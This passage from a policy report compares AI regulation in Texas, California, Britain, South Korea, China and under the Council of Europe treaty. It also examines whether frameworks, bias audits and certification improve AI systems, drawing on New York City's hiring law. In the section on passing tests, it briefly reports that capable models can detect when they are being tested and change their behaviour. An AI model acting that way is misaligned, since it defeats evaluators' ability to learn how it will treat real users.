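The defence in the Texas statute may be narrower than several law firms suggest. They summarise it as protecting anyone who substantially complies with NIST's framework or a similar one. But in the passage that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, the clause on NIST's generative AI profile appears in a list of ways a company might discover its own violation, and it ends with the words "an internal review process". On this reading, a company must both follow the profile and find the problem through an internal review. A company that followed the profile but first heard of the problem from the attorney general might have no defence. Texas courts will have to decide whether this reading is correct.

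The defence also matters less than it seems, because the Texas act bans only intentional discrimination, and an unequal effect is not enough to prove intent. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.70 would not by itself break the act, so an employer would be in much the same position whether it had worked through every NIST subcategory or none.

Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. This keeps the law up to date, but it also lets a federal agency change a legal defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. If NIST deleted its advice on misinformation, as the White House wants, companies in Texas could ignore that advice and still qualify for the defence.

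### California makes the safety policy a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned the companies' central promise in the Seoul commitments, to publish a frontier safety policy, into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must:

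- publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce the risk, use outside evaluators and protect model weights, and how they take account of national and international standards
- follow that framework
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, or earlier
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
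- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

Under SB 53, xAI would probably have had to publish its report on Grok 4 when it released the model, instead of a month later. The law's duty on internal models is just as significant, because the EU's AI Act leaves out models a company keeps for its own research.

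Under SB 53, each developer still chooses its own risk thresholds and may loosen them, provided it publishes the revised policy and its reasons within 30 days. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause could lawfully do so again, but they can no longer lawfully publish a strict policy and follow a looser one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for these companies. For a developer that only just reaches the revenue threshold, it is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

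New York has also passed a law on frontier models, so developers may soon have to satisfy several states at once.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law, which is known as preemption, but only Congress or a court can make that happen. Trump has tried to get both to act. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a proposal for preemption. By June, according to Pillsbury, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, and members of both parties had drafted a bill to suspend certain state AI laws temporarily.

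GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, pointed out that none of this had cancelled a state AI law by June. At the end of September, Duball said Congress was at an impasse. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report. The pressure may still have had some effect, since Colorado's legislature repealed its law while facing a lawsuit, a hostile federal government and complaints from industry.

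Companies have a fair argument for replacing state laws with a single federal one, since a start-up that sells a hiring tool in 50 states could otherwise have to give applicants 50 different notices. But if Congress suspended the state laws without replacing them, the main federal limit on frontier developers would be an accord that they can break without penalty.

### Britain: five principles and no bill

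In March 2023 the British government published a white paper with five principles for AI:

1. safety, security and robustness
2. appropriate transparency and explainability
3. fairness
4. accountability and governance
5. contestability and redress.

The principles are close to the OECD's, though few lists give redress its own heading. Ministers asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines, finance and competition, to apply the principles in their own fields, rather than creating an AI regulator. They chose not to put the principles into law at first, but said they might later give regulators a duty to take them into account.

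This works reasonably well where a regulator already has strong powers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and in November 2024 published almost 300 recommendations to them. Some tools had filtered out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some had guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. The office can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But that power comes from data protection law and does not depend on the five principles.

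The approach works badly for risks that no regulator is responsible for. If a general-purpose model could help someone design a toxin, for example, the data protection office and the medicines regulator could do little about it. The Conservative government accepted in February 2024 that the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules. Labour then won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, the new government mentioned "appropriate legislation".

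By the end of 2025 ministers had not introduced the bill. In November 2026 Britain joined the voluntary Paris Call. The British government, which hosted the first summit, has therefore spent three years asking developers for access to their models without taking the power to require it. Developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time. This makes it less convincing for ministers to reply that the institute has tested important models anyway, and that a law passed in 2024 might already be out of date.

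### South Korea's comprehensive law

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. One of its opening principles is that people affected by an AI system should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind its result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Like the qualifier in the OECD's text, this one gives companies grounds for not providing an explanation.

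The more specific duties depend on the system:

- **Generative AI:** Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses it, and label what it produces. Realistic fakes need a label that people can clearly recognise.
- **High-impact AI:** This covers uses such as hiring, loan decisions, health care and energy supply. Companies must manage risks, explain results where feasible, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records.
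- **The largest models:** Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the government.

Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to deal with the Ministry of Science and ICT.

On paper, this covers much of the same ground as the EU's AI Act, but the penalties are much smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €18,000, and it applies only to failing to give users notice, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry. If a supplier's hiring tool prevented recruiters from reversing a rejection, the ministry could fine the supplier only after investigating, and only if the supplier disobeyed an order to correct the problem. In the EU, the supplier in the earlier example, with a turnover of €2 billion,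 could be fined up to €60 million, more than 3,000 times as much.

The ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could prepare. South Korea's fines are too small to deter a large company, though an order to suspend a service might. Its duties already apply, with small and delayed fines, whereas European lawmakers kept the heavy fines but postponed the high-risk duties.

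### China: pass marks for chatbots

China regulates particular services as they appear, and backs the rules with standards from state committees. It first made rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Seven government bodies then issued measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. These apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to research or to tools companies use only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

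The measures are general. Providers must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and personal data, and improve accuracy and transparency. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might undermine the state.

In early 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that made these demands measurable. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. To discourage providers from blocking everything, the model may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 harmless questions.

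The committee later turned the document into a recommended national standard. It is formally voluntary, but providers follow it because the authorities expect it in the security assessment. A standard for AI can therefore contain numerical requirements, although ISO/IEC 42001 does not. The committee's requirements were much easier to agree on because one government ultimately decides what counts as an acceptable answer.

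The main objection to the Chinese approach is that a high score partly measures censorship, because many of the questions test whether a chatbot avoids political subjects. The assessment also covers discrimination and dangerous errors, but a foreign reader cannot tell from a pass how well the model did on those.

China's guidance on the dangers that dominated the Bletchley Park summit has less legal force than its rules on labelling AI-generated content. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025, discusses misuse for weapons and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has made services mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata.

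If a provider breaks China's generative AI measures, the authorities can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service. Fines come from older laws, such as the personal information law, which sets a maximum of 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for a serious breach. The generative AI measures apply to public chatbots and do not cover hiring tools, but under the personal information law, applicants rejected by such a tool can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

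### The Council of Europe's treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council, which is separate from the EU, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The EU, the UK, the US and Israel signed the treaty on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

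The treaty obliges governments to make sure that AI activities respect seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Governments must also:

- provide effective remedies when AI violates human rights, including enough information for people to challenge a decision
- see that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, where appropriate
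- identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The duties therefore cover the benefits office in the earlier example, while a private employer's hiring tool might be subject only to measures the government considered appropriate. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

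Signing the treaty does not oblige a government to carry it out. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and none had done so by the end of 2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration but is unlikely to ratify, because Washington has since come to prefer self-policing.

Enforcement would be light even then. Governments would report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and each would need an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. There is no court and there are no fines, and the parties would settle disputes by negotiation. The treaty would still give people more than the OECD's Recommendation does, because a government that offered no remedy would be breaking international law. But a rejected applicant could usually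 rely on it only through national legislation, which many signatories have yet to pass.

### Who is bound, who checks and what a breach costs

| Instrument | Status | Who is bound | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Federal agencies; developers of the largest models had to report | Commerce Department | None now |
| US rules on agencies' use of AI (2025) | Issued April 2025 | Federal agencies | The agencies and the White House budget office | The agency must stop using the system |
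| US model-testing framework (August 2026) | Voluntary; unpublished on 10 September 2026 | Nobody | Federal agencies, if a developer gives access | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Six companies, "morally" | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | None |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions (2026) | Duties start 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays them | Developers and users of tools that influence important decisions | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation |
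| Texas's AI act (2025) | In force since January 2026 | Developers and users of AI in Texas | Attorney general | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation; up to $40,000 a day if it continues |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Attorney general; the emergency office receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| UK's five principles (2023) | Not in law | Nobody directly | Existing regulators | Only under other laws |
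| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2024) | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least a year | Companies that develop AI or offer products that use it | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | In force since August 2023 | Providers of services to the public | Cyberspace authorities and other ministries | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
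| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No ratifications by the end of 2025 | Governments that ratify, once it is in force | A conference of the parties and national oversight bodies | None |

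## Does following the guidance make AI systems more trustworthy?

Many organisations have adopted guidance on trustworthy AI, and some have changed how they work, but few studies have measured whether their systems then behave better. Even after New York City began legally requiring bias audits of some hiring tools in 2023, researchers who studied the law's first months could not tell whether discrimination had risen or fallen.

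### Adoption, conduct and results

An organisation may adopt a framework without changing how it works, or make changes that don't improve its AI systems. For example, recruiters might start checking a hiring tool's rejections but approve each one within seconds, so the same people still miss out on interviews.

Adoption is easy to count only when it is public. By March 2025, for example, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published safety policies. Use of NIST's framework is much harder to count because organisations do not have to report it.

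Evidence on conduct is mixed. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Telling some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, had no observable effect on their answers. Reading a general code once is a much weaker measure than running a management system with yearly audits, so the result provides little evidence about ISO/IEC 42001. But it gives good reason to doubt that publishing principles is enough.

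For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already rely on AI. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing the risks. Eleven complained of a lack of AI-specific standards, ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith", and six raised a lack of systematic testing for bias. Only three mentioned an AI council or steering committee. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and did not include machine learning engineers, so these counts cannot show how common the problems are. They are more useful for showing where good intentions are not carried out, for example between a compliance department and the people who run the system.

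One employer told researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law there. The law clearly changed the employer's conduct, but applicants may not have benefited. Human recruiters could be more or less biased than the tools, and the law does not require anyone to audit the recruiters.

To find out whether guidance improves AI systems, researchers would need to compare organisations that adopted it with similar ones that did not, both before and after adoption. Suppose certified companies' tools wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants, while other companies' tools wrongly reject 4%. Certification may have halved the errors, or careful companies may already have had a 2% error rate and sought certification because they expected to pass.

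Neither the experiment nor the interviews made such a comparison. For now, the claim that following the OECD's principles, NIST's framework or an ISO/IEC standard makes a system behave better rests mostly on plausible reasoning. A company is more likely to find faults if it looks for them, and to fix them if it has put somebody in charge.

### Why principles work better in medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt explained why adopting principles might change so little. Most sets of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that medicine can put such principles into practice because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

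| Condition | In medicine | In AI development, according to Mittelstadt | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common aims | Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors must put the patient first | Developers owe users no such duty, and their companies answer to shareholders | Little |
| Professional norms | Doctors share a long tradition and detailed codes of what a good doctor does | Developers come from many disciplines, and their codes are short and general | Little for developers; some competence criteria for auditors |
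| Proven methods | Ethics committees, training and past cases help doctors apply principles to a particular patient | Developers have no tested way to turn principles into design decisions | Many more methods, but little proof that they work |
| Accountability | Doctors can lose their licence, and patients can sue | Breaking a principle rarely has consequences | The most, though some legal duties have yet to start |

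Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the market rewards speed and user engagement more than trustworthiness. They point out that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. A hospital can also put money before patients, but its doctors have a professional duty to object and must answer to a licensing body.

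Methods were scarce in 2019, but the problem now is closer to a surplus of unproven ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite Ojewale and colleagues (2025), who examined 435 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners. Many of the tools helped with evaluation but did not give people what they need to turn an audit's findings into consequences for the organisation.

Accountability has improved most because lawmakers intervened. California can now fine a large AI developer that breaks its own safety policy, though the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect.

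Elizabeth Seger replied to such criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that high-level principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argued that they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of AI development. For instance, a shared principle of fairness might help an engineer raise a concern without seeming eccentric. This is plausible, though a change in culture is even harder to measure than a change in procedure.

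Another reply is that AI should be compared with aviation, not medicine. Airline passengers depend on tests, certification and accident investigations rather than an engineer's professional oath, and these safeguards work even if the engineer is motivated mainly by money. AI could become safe in the same way without developers ever forming a profession. But half of Mittelstadt's argument would still hold, because aviation needs proven methods and accountability as much as medicine does.

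Medicine's history also suggests that norms are less effective than accountability. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. The doctors had a tradition of medical ethics more than two thousand years old, but the study ended only after a newspaper exposed it.

Defenders of principles can add that lawmakers turned several of the EU expert group's seven requirements into binding articles. Mittelstadt could agree, because he claimed only that principles *alone* cannot guarantee ethical AI. He proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems and focusing more on the ethics of organisations than on those of individual developers.

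### Why fairness is hard to measure

People can only check whether a system has a property, such as fairness, if they agree on what the property is. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, notes that many definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible when groups differ in their underlying rates, such as the share of applicants who are qualified.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to become crane operators, and a tool shortlists some of them:

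| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 100 | 40 |

The tool is fair by two common definitions. A qualified man and a qualified woman both have an 80% chance of being shortlisted, and 80% of the people shortlisted in each group are qualified. It is unfair by two other definitions. It shortlists 50% of the men but only 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.40. An unqualified man has a 20% chance of being shortlisted (100 of 500), compared with 5% for an unqualified woman (40 of 800).

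Better engineering could reduce the errors, but as long as some unqualified people get through, the tool cannot satisfy all four definitions. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 how the quantities depend on one another:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here f is the share of unqualified people who get shortlisted, p is the share of applicants who are qualified, v is the share of shortlisted people who are qualified, and t is the share of qualified people who get shortlisted. In this example v and t are both 0.8 for men and women, but p is 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women, so f has to differ between men and women. If the employer shortlisted 500 women as well, at least 300 of them would be unqualified, because only 200 qualified women applied.

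The definition of fairness the employer should use depends partly on why fewer women are qualified. If the local training college used to turn women away, the employer might reasonably shortlist some unqualified women and train them, but it should not do this if the job is dangerous and starts tomorrow. If a principle only calls for fairness, the employer gets to choose the definition, and it can usually find one that its tool already meets.

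### Passing a test without having the property

A system can also pass a test of fairness without being fair, and New York's bias audits contain several examples. An audit must report an impact ratio for each group, which is the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. If a tool gives scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 published audits and found that some of these figures had little to do with how employers use the tools.

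One problem is that comparing how many men and women score above the median can hide differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined used randomly generated scores. Random scores are unrelated to an applicant's sex or race, so almost any tool would look fair if an auditor replaced its actual scores with random ones.

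Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 150 women selected, or 27%) and 1.2 if it selected them all.

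Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is still far too high to treat a published ratio as proof.

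The most capable models pose a testing problem that a hiring tool does not. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that such models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A tester may then learn how the model behaves during a test but not how it will treat customers.

Results also go out of date. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, reviewed thirteen frameworks for auditing AI and found that they rely mainly on documents, with little automation or continuous monitoring. An annual review suits a tool that changes once a year better than an AI agent that starts using new software every week. The researchers propose a framework that would collect evidence continuously, as companies already do in cybersecurity. Their framework earned a top rating for readiness, but they designed the benchmark themselves.

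Even a developer with good measurements may not know which part of a system to change. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, argue that this is because lawyers and standards writers list properties such as transparency, while engineers describe components that rank items or recognise objects. Developers had similar trouble applying EU data protection law, partly because they could not relate its requirements to their code.

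Di Scala and colleagues propose a common vocabulary in which a developer would record what each component does and which properties it helps or harms, so that the developer knows where to look for problems. For example, a component that recommends products might support robustness because its results are consistent, but increase bias because it favours items that are already popular. The vocabulary is an initial design, and the researchers offer no data on whether it helps. They also say it should not serve as a stamp of approval, which is sensible, because labelling a component as a possible source of bias does not measure how biased it is.

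### Is binding force enough? New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of whether compulsory rules solve these problems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Employers must also explain how to request an alternative, but they don't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

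For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audits and notices as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers also emailed the employers. Together, the students and researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

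| | Employers checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers may not all have broken the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have sent the notice by email, which the law allows, or put the audit on a page the students missed. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

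Employers can say this because they largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, it applies to an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on references. If that employer instead gave the score 30% and experience 40%, it would not need an audit, even though applicants would face the same software and could not see the weights.

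Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a breach. They concluded that, for the same reason, researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination in hiring.

The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply, but applicants or federal regulators could use the figure as evidence in a discrimination case. Penalties for one violation a day at the highest rate would total $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it safer not to publish the audit. Several auditors said in interviews for a related study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

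This may help explain why the published results looked so good. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their 116 audits. Both findings can be true because each report contains many ratios. The earlier 386 came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50).

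The law also leaves much to auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor described tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The employer chooses and pays the auditor. Two of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed in Ireland and the UK spoke of financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance.

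Public enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. They also found that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

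The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. This is an early sign that enforcement may change conduct, though lawyers have a commercial interest in making the risk sound serious.

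Legal requirements are not enough on their own, but New York's experience is a poor argument for going back to voluntary principles. Without the law, the public would probably never have seen most of the 116 audits. The law's main faults were in its design, and the city could correct them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits in a standard format, with old versions kept available. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a tool that the law covers. A missing audit from an employer that declared such a tool would then indicate a violation, and a false declaration would be a clear breach.

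Regulators can also inspect the tools, as Britain's data protection office did when it audited suppliers of recruitment software. New York regulates only the employers, most of which lease their tools and cannot see how they work.

### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certifying systems by their results. In their view, buyers cannot tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one with similar marketing, so they will not pay more for it. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after used cars whose faults only the seller knows. Voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses helps competitors and people who might sue, a risk it can avoid by keeping quiet.

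The Digital Trust Council published the paper in July 2026. It compares ten existing instruments and rates them as strong, partial or none on several criteria, including these five:

| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation and assessments | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and due diligence guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
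| NIST framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark for language models | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification scheme | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
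| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | None |

The researchers conclude that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, and that only the Swiss label gives buyers a strong signal. They propose that independent bodies certify deployed systems in tiers, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of benefit. A benefits office's software might earn the lowest tier with evidence that it rarely misreads forms, and a higher one with evidence that more eligible people receive their money on time.

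The ratings are the researchers' judgements from published documents, and some are debatable. They rate the AI Act "strong" on assurance, although most providers of listed systems will assess themselves. They rate ISO/IEC 42001 "none" on market signal, although suppliers advertise their certificates. The choice of criteria also favours the conclusion, because UNESCO and the OECD never set out to help customers compare products. The table is best read as a summary of what each instrument covers, not as evidence that a system with more "strong" ratings behaves better.

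The best precedent the researchers offer is SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how service companies protect customer data. Large customers began to demand it from suppliers, which made it almost compulsory without a law. But those customers wanted to protect their own data, whereas an employer buying a hiring tool loses little when the tool wrongly rejects someone, so it may be content with a cheap certificate.

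Certification would also have New York's problems unless someone other than the supplier chose the auditor and decided what counts as a good result. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that governance needs to be independent and that the people affected need to help define benefit. They also note that Connecticut passed a law in 2026 creating a pilot programme for organisations that verify AI systems against goals set by the state, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

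### The case for soft law, and against it

Defenders of soft law can fairly say that it has done much of what legislation has struggled to do, and that it is faster. Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration in under two months, while the EU's rules for hiring tools will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

Voluntary guidance is also easier to correct than law. When generative AI made the OECD's definition of an AI system look dated, its members rewrote the definition without seeking approval from 38 parliaments. New York's lawmakers, by contrast, built their law around a few ratios for race and sex, and employers have kept reporting them while researchers have documented the ratios' faults. If experts do not yet know how to measure a risk, a voluntary framework lets them try several methods before a legislature makes one compulsory.

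Rival countries can agree on soft law even when they would not agree on a treaty. The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi declaration. Neither would likely have let foreign inspectors examine its most capable models, so the realistic alternative was probably no agreement at all.

Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force later, if courts use it to judge negligence or buyers write it into contracts. Once a detailed standard exists, a company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Lawmakers can borrow from voluntary guidance too, as California did with the Seoul commitments.

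Each of these advantages has a drawback. Companies can revise a voluntary promise as easily as governments can, and four leading developers have already weakened their pledges to pause. Rivals often agree quickly because they commit to little. A weak standard can help a careless company in court by making its conduct look normal, though judges need not accept that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although most tugs did not carry them.

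A more serious drawback is that ministers can point to a voluntary agreement as a reason to delay legislation, as Britain has done for three years. Seven of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought that fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat to police companies, although five worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

On balance, soft law is useful for developing tests and agreeing on terms, but it does little to protect people who have no bargaining power. A large bank can refuse to buy a model unless the developer follows a standard, but a job applicant usually cannot choose which tool screens her application and has no contract that would let her demand a better one.
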